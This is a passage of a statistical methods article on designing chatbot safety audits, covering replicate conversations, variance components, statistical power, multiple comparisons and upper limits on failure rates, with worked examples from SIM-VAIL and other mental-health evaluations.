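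NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the US standards agency's guidance on the statistics of AI testing, gives a real example of how an overall score can obscure differences in variation. A group of language models averaged about 83% both on questions about simple tables and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same table question than on repeats of the same logic question, but their performance varied more across the different table questions.

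An auditor cannot use a single ICC to decide how to expand an audit. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, makes this point and proposes estimating each variance component separately instead. An ICC of 0.75 can occur when chatbots differ a lot and profiles differ little, or the reverse, and the auditor should expand the audit differently in each case.

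### Fixed and random profiles

The margin of error around a chatbot's average depends on whether the auditor is drawing conclusions about the profiles in the test or about a wider population of users. Statisticians call the profiles fixed if the conclusions cover only those profiles, and random if the profiles represent others the auditor might have used.

NIST draws the same distinction, using "benchmark accuracy" for a model's performance on the exact questions in a test and "generalized accuracy" for its performance on the larger population of similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

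Weilnhammer and colleagues test every effect on conversation scores against replicate error. Each of the 270 cells has three replicates, which provide two independent differences, so the error term has 270 × 2 = 540 degrees of freedom. This is the right test for claims about these 30 profiles, and it shows that the differences between chatbots would very probably persist if the team ran the same profiles again. Using it to support a claim about users in general would be pseudoreplication.

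The published figures also allow a stricter test. It treats the five vulnerabilities as a sample of the mental-health problems users might have, and so compares the differences between chatbots with how much those differences vary across vulnerabilities (the chatbot-by-vulnerability interaction). Dividing the chatbot figure, 102.4, by the interaction figure, 4.65, gives an *F* of about 22 on 8 and 32 degrees of freedom. The table applies the same method to other effects. The article does not report any of these recalculated values.

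| Effect | Published *F* | What the auditor treats as a sample | Recalculated *F* | Needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 102.4 | Vulnerabilities | 22.0 | 2.2 |
| Chatbot | 102.4 | Intents | 44.3 | 2.2 |
| Vulnerability | 105.7 | Intents | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Intent | 26.7 | Vulnerabilities | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The differences between chatbots and the effect of vulnerability remain clear, but the average effect of intent does not. Its size depends so much on the vulnerability that five vulnerabilities are not enough to show that, for instance, users who seek dependence would be riskier on average across other mental-health problems. This is consistent with the article, which emphasises that the effect of an intent depends on the user. A ranking of intents is therefore much weaker evidence about new kinds of user than a ranking of chatbots.

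The stricter test still relies on the assumption that the five vulnerabilities are a random sample of all mental-health problems. The psychiatrists chose them to cover a wide range. If the chatbots behave quite differently with, say, eating disorders, data on these five won't show it.

The choice can change a result even when the data stay the same. In Kishore's simulated example, averaging three models' ratings over four wordings of the instructions gave a reliability of 0.93 if the three models stood for any capable model, and 0.98 if the claim covered only those three. Kishore argues that the higher figure is legitimate only for the narrower claim and that researchers should report which claim they are making.

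### More repeats or more profiles

Let *σ_p*² be the variance of one chatbot's long-run scores across profiles and *σ_e*² the variance between replicates. With *n* profiles and *r* replicates of each, the standard error of the chatbot's average is

√(*σ_p*² / *n* + *σ_e*² / (*nr*))

if the profiles are random. If they are fixed, the first term disappears. Extra replicates reduce only the second term, but extra profiles reduce both. The table uses a profile variance of 3 and a replicate variance of 1, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.75.

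| Design for one chatbot | Conversations | Claim covers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 profiles, 1 replicate each | 30 | Similar users | 0.365 |
| 30 profiles, 3 replicates each | 90 | Similar users | 0.333 |
| 90 profiles, 1 replicate each | 90 | Similar users | 0.211 |
| 30 profiles, 3 replicates each | 90 | These 30 profiles | 0.105 |

Tripling the number of conversations by repeating each profile reduces the standard error by only 9%. Even unlimited repeats could not reduce it by more than 13%, to 0.316. Using the same 60 extra conversations for new profiles reduces it by 42%. The last row has the smallest error because it supports the narrowest claim.

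With the lower ICC of 0.59 estimated for a typical SIM-VAIL chatbot, three replicates would reduce the standard error by 15%, and unlimited replicates by 23%. Replicates help more when chance accounts for a larger share of the variation, but they still help less than new profiles.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues found almost the same limits in real data from programming tests (*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 2026). They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems with two versions of the instructions, and ran every combination five times. An automatic checker marked each of the 15,840 programs as right or wrong. Unlimited repetition could narrow the error margin by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the most variable answers. The median ICC was 0.744, very close to SIM-VAIL's.

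On average, a model succeeded in all five attempts or failed in all five on 79.7% of the problems, so repeating those problems added almost no information.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated the margin of error an evaluator would get by treating all 495 runs of a model as independent. For a claim about new problems, it was about half as wide as it should be. For a claim about the same 99 problems, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise. With correct margins for new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs of models in the ranking were too close to separate.

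Repetition probably looks less useful in the tests by Zhou and colleagues than it would in a mental-health audit, because they ran most models at a temperature of only 0.3 and each test was a single request. They warn that multi-turn conversations need separate measurements, and that tests with more problems of medium difficulty would benefit more from repeats.

Messing reaches a similar conclusion with MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With a fixed number of calls, asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used the calls for more questions first and then for different wordings. Several published AI tests have error margins calculated only from repeated runs of the same questions. Messing advises readers to treat such margins as lower bounds.

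### Comparing chatbots on the same profiles

Repeats are more valuable when the auditor wants to compare two chatbots. If both talk to the same simulated users, their scores form pairs, as in the branching experiment, and subtracting one from the other removes the profile term. Only the interaction and the replicate error remain. The standard error of the difference is

√(2*σ_cp*² / *n* + 2*σ_e*² / (*nr*))

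where *σ_cp*² is the interaction variance. In SIM-VAIL, this is only about 0.38 times the replicate variance. Going from one replicate to three therefore reduces the standard error of a comparison by 28%, compared with 15% for a single chatbot's average. Unlimited repeats could reduce it by 47%. Tripling the number of profiles would still do more than tripling the repeats, with a reduction of 42%.

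Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in a very large set of comparisons between models, mostly on mathematics and programming tests. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model's different answers to the same question. In an audit, data noise corresponds to variation from the choice of profiles, and prediction noise corresponds to replicate error. When two models answered the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise.

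One of Wang's examples is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The table shows how far apart two models scoring near 50% must be for the difference to be statistically significant.

| Analysis | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the two models' scores as unrelated | 11 points | 8 points |
| Compares the models problem by problem | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

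Averaging over many answers helps much more when the evaluator also compares the models problem by problem. An auditor who repeats every conversation but compares only the chatbots' overall averages, each with its own error margin, loses much of the benefit.

Wang and Zhou and colleagues seem to disagree about the value of repetition mostly because they measured different things. Zhou and colleagues, who found little value in it, calculated the limit for one model's score, where differences in difficulty between problems remain. In Wang's comparisons, most of those differences cancel. Temperature also matters, since on one programming test Wang found that data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8. SIM-VAIL's chatbots ran at 1, so its comparisons should behave more like Wang's. But Wang's tests all had right and wrong answers, and it is unclear whether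 safety scores follow the same pattern in general.

### What an audit loses with one conversation per cell

The calculations so far favour 90 profiles with one conversation each over 30 profiles with three. But with only one conversation per profile, an auditor cannot measure replicate error, and so cannot calculate the ICC or an error margin for a claim about the tested profiles alone. Nor can the auditor tell whether a chatbot failed by chance or because it tends to handle that profile badly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that measuring replicate error is the main reason to repeat a test. An evaluator can calculate the error margin for new problems from single runs, but has to repeat at least some problems to find out how the variance divides.

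Two or three runs on some of the tests are enough to estimate the intraclass correlation (ICC). When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half of their problems to predict the ICC on the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced it only to 0.08.

A mixed design can therefore keep most of both advantages. With 90 conversations per chatbot, an auditor could use 60 profiles and hold a second conversation for 30 of them. Given the variances in the earlier example, the standard error for similar users would be 0.25, compared with 0.333 for 30 profiles with three replicates and 0.211 for 90 profiles with one. The auditor could still estimate replicate error from the 30 pairs, but would know less about each individual cell.

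Cost can also favour repeats, because a new profile takes expert time while a new conversation takes only computing. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget:

*r* = √((*σ_e*² / *σ_p*²) × (cost of a new profile / cost of a conversation))

With a profile variance of 3 and a replicate variance of 1, three replicates are best when adding a profile takes the same resources as 27 conversations. In SIM-VAIL, nine chatbots share each profile, so each new profile requires at least nine conversations, which raises that figure to 243. For comparisons between chatbots, the interaction variance of 0.38 replaces the profile variance, and the figure falls to about 31.

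The psychiatrists' time for each SIM-VAIL profile could easily have cost more than 31 automated conversations. Three repeats are therefore reasonable for comparing chatbots, but harder to justify for estimating one chatbot's average across many kinds of user. The exact number of repeats matters less than the formula suggests. In the programming study, using five repeats would have widened the error margin by only 9% if new problems had cost a tenth of the assumed price.

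### Stable totals and unstable cells

A chatbot's average score can stay steady across runs of an audit while its results on individual tests change. In *AgentPersonaBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model playing a described person makes choices that fit that person. For example, a model playing a vegan should not order meat, even though the task never mentions veganism. They ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, three times on all 2,460 tasks. The table shows the average pass rates, with the standard deviation across the three runs in brackets.

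| Type of task | Number of tasks | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 502 | 86.1% (0.9) | 64.9% (2.0) |
| Chat | 565 | 71.9% (0.7) | 60.1% (0.4) |
| Website | 707 | 77.2% (1.2) | 56.8% (0.7) |
| Desktop app | 686 | 69.7% (0.6) | 55.6% (0.4) |

The totals barely moved. The largest standard deviation was 2.0 points, and Sol beat Luna in every run on every type of task.

Individual tasks were much less stable. Two runs of the same model agreed on between 74.3% and 92.0% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If a model passes 60% of its tasks, two unrelated runs would agree on 52% of them (36% where both pass and 16% where both fail). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.75 and was lowest for chat, where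 the conversation partner's messages also varied.

For Luna's chat tasks, kappa was 0.47. At a pass rate of about 60%, about 144 of the 565 tasks had a different result in a second run. But the standard deviation of the total was only 0.4 points, or about two tasks, because nearly as many tasks changed from fail to pass as from pass to fail. This is partly luck, since this many changes would normally move the total by about 1.5 points.

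Huang and colleagues first used single runs to study which tasks one model failed and another passed. After repeating the runs, they concluded that a single run is enough to compare models to within a few points, but that claims about particular tasks are less certain.

SIM-VAIL's results also become less certain as the claims become more specific. The percentages below are values of 1 − 1/*F*, calculated from the published *F* statistics. Each estimates how much of the observed variation in a pattern of scores would remain without replicate error.

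| Pattern in the scores | Published *F* | Share not due to replicate error |
|---|---|---|
| Some chatbots are worse overall | 102.4 | 99% |
| A chatbot is unusually bad with one vulnerability | 4.65 | 78% |
| A chatbot is unusually bad with one intent | 2.31 | 57% |
| A chatbot is unusually bad with one exact combination | 1.6 | 38% |

Each chatbot's overall average is based on 90 conversations, so chance has almost no effect on the spread between chatbots. The patterns for single vulnerabilities are based on 18 conversations each and are still fairly reliable. But when a chatbot seems especially weak on one combination of vulnerability and intent, beyond what its other scores would predict, the result is less reliable, because more than half of the variation at this level is noise. Before a company changes its chatbot because of such a result, it should run new conversations with that combination.

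## What three conversations can and cannot detect

With three conversations per cell, an audit usually misses a rare failure and can seldom detect a difference between two chatbots on a single profile. It is much better at detecting a difference across 30 profiles, because each chatbot then has 90 conversations. Researchers measure this ability as statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and they usually aim for at least 80%.

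### Finding a rare failure

If a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent conversations are all safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure in three independent conversations is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The table gives this chance for other failure rates, and the number of conversations an auditor needs to raise it to 95%.

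| Failure rate | 3 conversations | 10 | 30 | 100 | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | over 99% | 29 |
| 30% | 66% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 9 |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 5 |

Three conversations will probably reveal a failure that happens half the time and miss one that happens a tenth of the time. Rare failures still matter for a popular product, since a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures in a million such conversations.

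The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after three safe conversations. The usual limit is the rate *p* at which three safe conversations would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)³ = 0.05 gives *p* = 63%, so an auditor cannot exclude, with 95% confidence, that the chatbot fails this user in more than half of conversations.

For larger samples, doctors use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An older contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. A new agent had caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of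 three, its true risk could still be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's.

The shortcut fails for very small samples. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use it for more than 30 cases. For three conversations, the shortcut gives a limit of 100%, so an auditor should use the exact formula.

Winkler and colleagues criticise the rule for ignoring what people already know. They prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a prior (how plausible each failure rate was beforehand) and updates it with the results. With so few conversations, the choice of prior makes a large difference. After three safe conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 53% if the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and 44% with another common "neutral" prior, which favours rates near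 0 and 100%.

An auditor might instead use a prior based on earlier audits, with an average failure rate of 5% and about as much weight as 20 conversations. The upper limit is then 15% before the auditor holds any conversations and 13% after three safe ones. Nearly all the difference between 13% and 63% therefore comes from the earlier audits, so the 13% figure can be trusted only to the extent that those audits resemble the new cell.

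A high upper limit is not always the cautious choice. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the rule of three for the test's false-positive rate, the baby's chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The upper limit therefore made a real illness look less likely. Similarly, an auditor who assumes that an old chatbot fails 63% of the time, because three safe conversations could not rule that out, will see almost any replacement as an improvement.

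### Two chatbots with the same user

Suppose chatbot A fails the manic user in all three conversations and chatbot B in none. This is the largest possible difference with three conversations each, yet it does not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

With three conversations per chatbot, Fisher's exact test cannot find a difference at the 5% level, even if chatbot A fails every time and chatbot B never does. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven if both were equally likely to fail. Three failures can fall among six conversations in 20 ways. One gives all the failures to A and another gives them all to B, so the two-sided *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four conversations each, a complete split has a *p*-value of 2/70, or 0.03, so four is the smallest number with which this test can find any difference at the 5% level. With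 ten each, if one chatbot never fails, the other must fail at least five times for the test to find a difference.

Detecting a realistic difference between two chatbots takes far more than three conversations with each. If one chatbot fails 10% of the time and the other 30%, an auditor needs about 60 conversations with each to have 80% power.

Scores contain more information than a count of failures, but three scores are still very few. The next table shows how large the true difference between two chatbots must be, in within-cell standard deviations, for a test to detect it with 80% power. The middle column is for an ordinary *t*-test, which estimates the standard deviation from the two cells alone. The last column assumes the auditor has a good estimate of the standard deviation from the whole audit.

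| Conversations with each chatbot | Standard deviation from two cells | Standard deviation from whole audit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores of 2, 3 and 8 in the invented cell have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. If both chatbots' scores varied that much, the *t*-test would need a true difference of almost ten points to separate them reliably. The largest possible difference on the 1-to-10 scale is nine points, so the test would have little chance of separating the chatbots however much they truly differed.

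Estimating the standard deviation from the whole audit helps because an audit like SIM-VAIL has 540 independent differences between replicates, while a pair of cells has only four. But this works only if all cells vary about equally. A chatbot that nearly always scores 1 varies much less than one that scores anywhere from 2 to 8. A shared estimate overstates the certainty of a difference between two highly variable cells and understates it for two steady ones.

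With three conversations per chatbot, an auditor should expect to miss most differences that would matter to users. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the chatbots are equally safe.

### The problem of 1,080 comparisons

Nine chatbots form 36 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of 30 profiles would take 36 × 30 = 1,080 tests. If all the chatbots were identical, about 54 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

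The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each comparison would then need a *p*-value below about 0.00005. In Fisher's test, even a complete split between two chatbots needs at least nine conversations per chatbot to reach that level.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false findings among reported findings, rather than the chance of even one false finding. The auditor sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/1,080, the second with 0.05 × 2/1,080, and so on. The auditor then reports every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold. This suits an audit meant to choose cells for a closer look, because checking a few false leads requires only some extra conversations.

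Choosing the worst-looking cells causes the same problem, even without a formal test. Suppose all 270 cells have a failure rate of exactly 10%. Each cell then has a 2.8% chance of two or more failures in three conversations, so about seven or eight cells would have that many by chance. A table of the worst cells would list them, and readers might well find explanations for why those chatbots mishandle those users. New conversations in those cells would still have a 10% failure rate.

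An auditor can avoid most of this by naming a few comparisons before the audit begins. The other results can still suggest what to test next, but the auditor needs new conversations to confirm them.

### Two chatbots across all the profiles

Three replicates are much more useful when the auditor compares two chatbots' averages over the same profiles. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning such comparisons. It was written for tests made up of questions, but profiles can take their place. The number of profiles needed is

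*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × (*ω*² + *σ_A*² / *K_A* + *σ_B*² / *K_B*) / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the difference the auditor wants to detect between the chatbots. *K_A* and *K_B* are the numbers of replicates per profile, and *σ_A*² and *σ_B*² are the variances between replicates. The variance *ω*² measures how much the true difference between the chatbots varies across profiles. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80.

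An auditor who already has a fixed set of profiles can turn the formula round to find the smallest detectable difference:

*δ* = 2.80 × √((*ω*² + *σ_A*² / *K_A* + *σ_B*² / *K_B*) / *n*)

Suppose there are 30 profiles and all three variances equal 1. With three replicates, the sum in the inner brackets is 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1.67. Dividing by 30, taking the square root and multiplying by 2.80 gives a detectable difference of 0.66 points. If the claim covers only these 30 profiles, *ω*² drops out of the formula and the detectable difference is smaller.

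| Replicates per profile | Detectable difference, similar users | Detectable difference, these 30 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 points | 0.72 points |
| 3 | 0.66 points | 0.42 points |
| 10 | 0.56 points | 0.23 points |
| Unlimited | 0.51 points | 0 |

With the same variance, the smallest difference a *t*-test can detect on one profile, with three conversations per chatbot, is about three points. Using all 30 profiles reduces that to 0.66. For claims about users similar to those profiled, going from three to ten conversations per profile with each chatbot adds 420 conversations in total but lowers the smallest detectable difference by only a tenth of a point, less than adding new profiles would.

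These figures are slightly optimistic because, with only 30 profiles, a *t*-test needs differences about 4% larger. An auditor who compares all 36 pairs of nine chatbots and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a difference of about 0.95 points instead of 0.66.

The relative sizes of the variances in this example are close to those in SIM-VAIL. There, the variance of the interaction between chatbot and profile was about 0.38 times the replicate variance. A difference between two chatbots includes two such interactions, so *ω*² is about 0.76 times the replicate variance. With three replicates, the detectable difference is about 0.6 replicate standard deviations, or 1.2 points if that standard deviation is two points. The two-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is well above this, but an audit of this size would often miss a half-point gap.

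To use the formula, an auditor needs variance estimates from a pilot study or an earlier audit, and it is easy to count replicate error twice. The observed difference between two chatbots on a profile includes replicate error as well as the true difference. With three replicates and the variances above, the observed differences have a variance of about 1.67 rather than 1. An auditor who enters 1.67 as *ω*² and then adds the replicate terms will get a detectable difference of 0.78 points instead of 0.66. Subtracting *σ_A*² / *K_A* and *σ_B*² / *K_B* from the observed variance first prevents this.

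Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain statistical power, using true/false questions as an example. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 in both cases, so the evaluator has gained nothing and can no longer reduce any of that variance by repeating the questions.

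### What a clean total can hide

Combining profiles also makes a clean result more informative. If a chatbot has no failures in 90 conversations, the upper limit on its average failure rate across the 30 profiles is 3.3%. This limit holds even if some profiles are riskier than others, because uneven risk makes a clean result less likely at the same average failure rate.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 90 scores in SIM-VAIL averaged 1.02, so none can have been higher than 3. If a failure means a score of 7 or more, the chatbot had none, and its average failure rate on these profiles, with that simulated user and judge, is probably below 3.3%.

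But the limit applies to the average failure rate across profiles, not to each profile. Suppose a chatbot fails in 60% of conversations with one profile and never fails with the other 29. Its average failure rate is 2%, well within the limit. The chance that all three conversations with the dangerous profile go well is 0.4³, or 6.4%, so about one audit in 16 would find no failures. The conversations with the other 29 profiles provide no direct evidence about that one.

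For this reason, an auditor with a specific worry should not rely on the total. If psychiatrists suspect that manic users with risky plans are in particular danger, 29 safe conversations with that profile would put an upper limit of about 10% on the chatbot's failure rate for it. Ninety conversations spread over all the profiles leave that limit at 63%.

### Does a small sample hide failures?

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, independent researcher Keita Broadwater (2026) compared small and large samples directly. Broadwater took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, five for each of 18 kinds of risk. Four models answered every prompt three times at temperature zero, as a typical benchmark might require, and then 100 times. GPT-4o mini judged each reply.

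In the three-sample phase, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. With 100 samples, their failure rates were far apart, though the size of the gap depended on the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful replies and replies without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
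| All of these and incoherent replies | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma often failed to refuse clearly, while GPT-OSS's most common fault was incoherent text. Under the judge's instructions, even a safe and ethical answer to a request with a harmful purpose counted as a failure unless it refused explicitly. An auditor who chose the definition of failure after seeing the results could make Gemma look either two and a half or eleven times as bad as GPT-OSS.

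Broadwater (2026) argues in a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, that shallow evaluation "systematically underestimates operational risk". This holds for one measure but not for another.

If a model fails on a prompt 5% of the time, three samples have a 14% chance of including a failure, and 100 samples have a 99% chance. The share of prompts with no observed failures therefore falls as each prompt is sampled more, even though the model has not changed. Broadwater found this decline in all four models.

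Three samples per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than 100, but not a systematically lower one. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, three samples will show no failures 86% of the time and a failure rate of at least 33% the rest of the time. These estimates average exactly 5%, and across 90 prompts the errors largely cancel.

Gemma scored 0.978 in the three-sample phase but failed 19.5% of the time in the 100-sample phase, partly because the phases used different scoring. A reply without a clear refusal earned half a point in the three-sample phase but counted as a complete failure in the 100-sample phase. Applying the half-point rule to the 100-sample results gives Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92.

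That still leaves Gemma 0.10 points short of its original score. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because the standard error of a score from 270 replies would be at most about 0.017. The phases probably differed in something other than the number of samples, such as how the scores were calculated or how the servers behaved. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that small samples underestimate risk on average. To test that, an auditor could draw three replies at random from each set of 100, score them by the same rule, and repeat this many times.

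The three-sample results in Broadwater's companion paper also suggest that most of the failures were habitual. The average failure rate was 14.4%, yet 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations had no failures, so the average rate among the remaining 18.3% must have been about 79%. Three samples are enough to find most failures of that kind. Larsen's recommendation of at least three samples works for prompts like these, where a model nearly always behaves the same way.

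### How many repeats other audits use

Recent mental-health and well-being audits range from one conversation per combination to 100 replies. Conversation-based examples include *ImpactBench* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), designed to measure how chatbots affect their users, and *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which simulated conversations with teenagers. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), also conversation-based, tested VERA-MH, a suicide-safety benchmark.

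At the other extreme, HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) describes a study in which Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each.

| Audit | Length of each test | Repeats per combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpactBench | Up to 6 turns | 1 | 48,540 |
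| SAFE-Teen | Up to 20 turns | About 1 | 32,555 |
| VERA-MH test | Up to 20 turns | 1 with each of 3 simulated users | 90 |
| SIM-VAIL | Up to 10 turns | 3 | 810 |
| McBain's questions | 1 reply | 100 | 9,000 |

Conversation length explains much of the difference in replicate counts. Broadwater estimates that generating and judging 50 single replies to each of 225 prompts costs about 95 cents per model. SIM-VAIL would have needed 27,000 conversations, or about 211,000 turns, to reach 100 replicates per cell.

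The audits also measure different things. ImpactBench has 809 metrics, such as whether a chatbot encourages students to think for themselves. Each metric has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, so every chatbot has six conversations per metric, all in different situations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculate margins of error by resampling whole metrics, a sensible way to estimate a chatbot's general pass rate without repeats. But a single failed scenario on their public website could be due to chance, and the main data cannot show whether it was.

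Researchers ran three repetitions in a small check with 48 scenarios and three chatbots to test whether giving the simulated user fixed goals at certain turns made conversations more consistent. Repeated conversations differed in whether they covered what the scenario was meant to test 6.1% of the time with the goals and 18.9% without them. Where such goals also make the scores vary less, an auditor gains statistical power without adding conversations, but the results then describe a narrower range of user behaviour.

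Like SIM-VAIL, the VERA-MH test has three conversations for each profile and chatbot, but it uses a different model as the simulated user in each one. If the three results differ, an auditor cannot tell whether the simulated user or chance was responsible, but the average depends less on the habits of one simulated user. The test was meant to check whether an automated judge agrees with clinicians, and varied conversations matter more for that purpose than exact repeats.

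The number of conversations is especially important in SAFE-Teen because of how failures are counted. Clinicians wrote the 106 scenarios, and Mock and colleagues branched them into 983 versions, about nine per scenario. The teenager might accept a suggestion to talk to a parent in one version and refuse it in another. A chatbot fails a safety criterion in a scenario if it fails in any of the branches. By that rule, the overall failure rate was 43.3% without special instructions about teenage users and 24.9% with them.

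Under the detection formula, a chatbot that failed a criterion in 10% of conversations would fail it in at least one of nine independent branches 61% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because branches share their early messages and not every criterion applies to every branch. Still, 43.3% is not the chance that one conversation goes wrong, and adding branches would tend to raise that percentage. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable, since both were tested on the same scenarios and in nearly the same number of conversations.

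McBain and colleagues wanted to know how often a chatbot answers a particular question, and 100 repeats are well suited to that. One of the researchers said in the Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?* (2025) that the chatbots never answered the very high-risk questions, while ChatGPT answered a high-risk question about poison every time. No answers in 100 attempts puts the true rate below about 3%, and 100 answers puts it above 97%. With three attempts, the same pattern would only have put the rates below 63% and above 37%.

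*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such studies, rates this evidence as the most methodologically robust so far. The evidence is limited by its small number of questions. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reused the same 30 questions with four models, again 100 times each, for 12,000 replies. It compared how often the models answered directly at each of the five risk levels. If the questions are spread evenly across the levels, each level has 600 replies per model but only six questions, so the results are much weaker evidence about how the models would answer other questions than about how they answer these.

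### Adding conversations where results disagree

An auditor can vary the number of repeats by cell. In a staged design, the auditor holds three conversations in each cell, then adds more only in cells where some of the three failed and others did not.

Suppose 27 of 270 cells have a failure rate of 30% and the other 243 never fail, so the true average is 3%. After three conversations per cell, on average 17 of the 27 risky cells will be mixed, nine will look clean and one will have failed all three times. The auditor then raises every mixed cell to 30 conversations. The audit takes about 1,270 conversations in total, instead of the 8,100 needed for 30 in every cell.

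The design saves a lot but misses a third of the risky cells. If their failure rate were 10%, it would miss 73% of them. A second stage in the mixed cells shows how often a known failure happens, but it cannot find failures that the first stage missed, so the auditor should also add conversations to a random sample of the clean cells.

The extra conversations can also distort the results, because the auditor used the scores to decide where to hold them. The table shows three ways to estimate the average failure rate in this example, where the true rate is 3%.

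| Method | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| Use only the first three conversations in each cell | 3.0% |
| Count all conversations together | 12.8% |
| Calculate a rate for each cell from all its conversations, then average the cells | 2.2% |

Pooling all the conversations overstates the risk fourfold because the risky cells contribute ten times as many conversations as the others. Averaging the cells' rates understates it. The second stage corrects the rates of mixed cells, which had somewhat more failures than usual in the first stage, but risky cells that happened to look clean never get a second stage, so their rates stay at zero. For the overall average, the auditor should use the first stage alone or combine it with the random sample of clean cells, using suitable weights.

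For a single mixed cell, the new conversations alone give a better estimate of the failure rate. A cell with a true failure rate of 10% is mixed only when one or two of its first three conversations fail, so the failure rate in those three averages 37% across such mixed cells. Combining them with 27 new conversations gives an expected estimate of 12.7%, compared with 10% from the new ones alone.

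A larger bias can arise if the auditor decides when to stop while watching the results. An auditor who stops at the first failure and divides one by the number of conversations will, on average, report a failure rate of 26% when the true rate is 10%. Testing for a difference between two chatbots after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%.

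Broadwater suggests stopping when the estimate becomes stable, which happened after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This rule is risky when failures are rare. Twenty safe conversations give a stable estimate of zero, but the upper limit on the failure rate is still 14%. A better rule is to stop when that limit is low enough for the decision, for example after 59 safe conversations if the auditor needs to exclude a failure rate above 5%.

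The auditor should write down the rule before the first conversation, including which cells will get more conversations, how many, and which of them will count towards each estimate. If the auditor will test for a difference after each of the two stages, a threshold of 2.5% for each test keeps the overall chance of a false finding at or below 5%.

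## How to report variation across repeats

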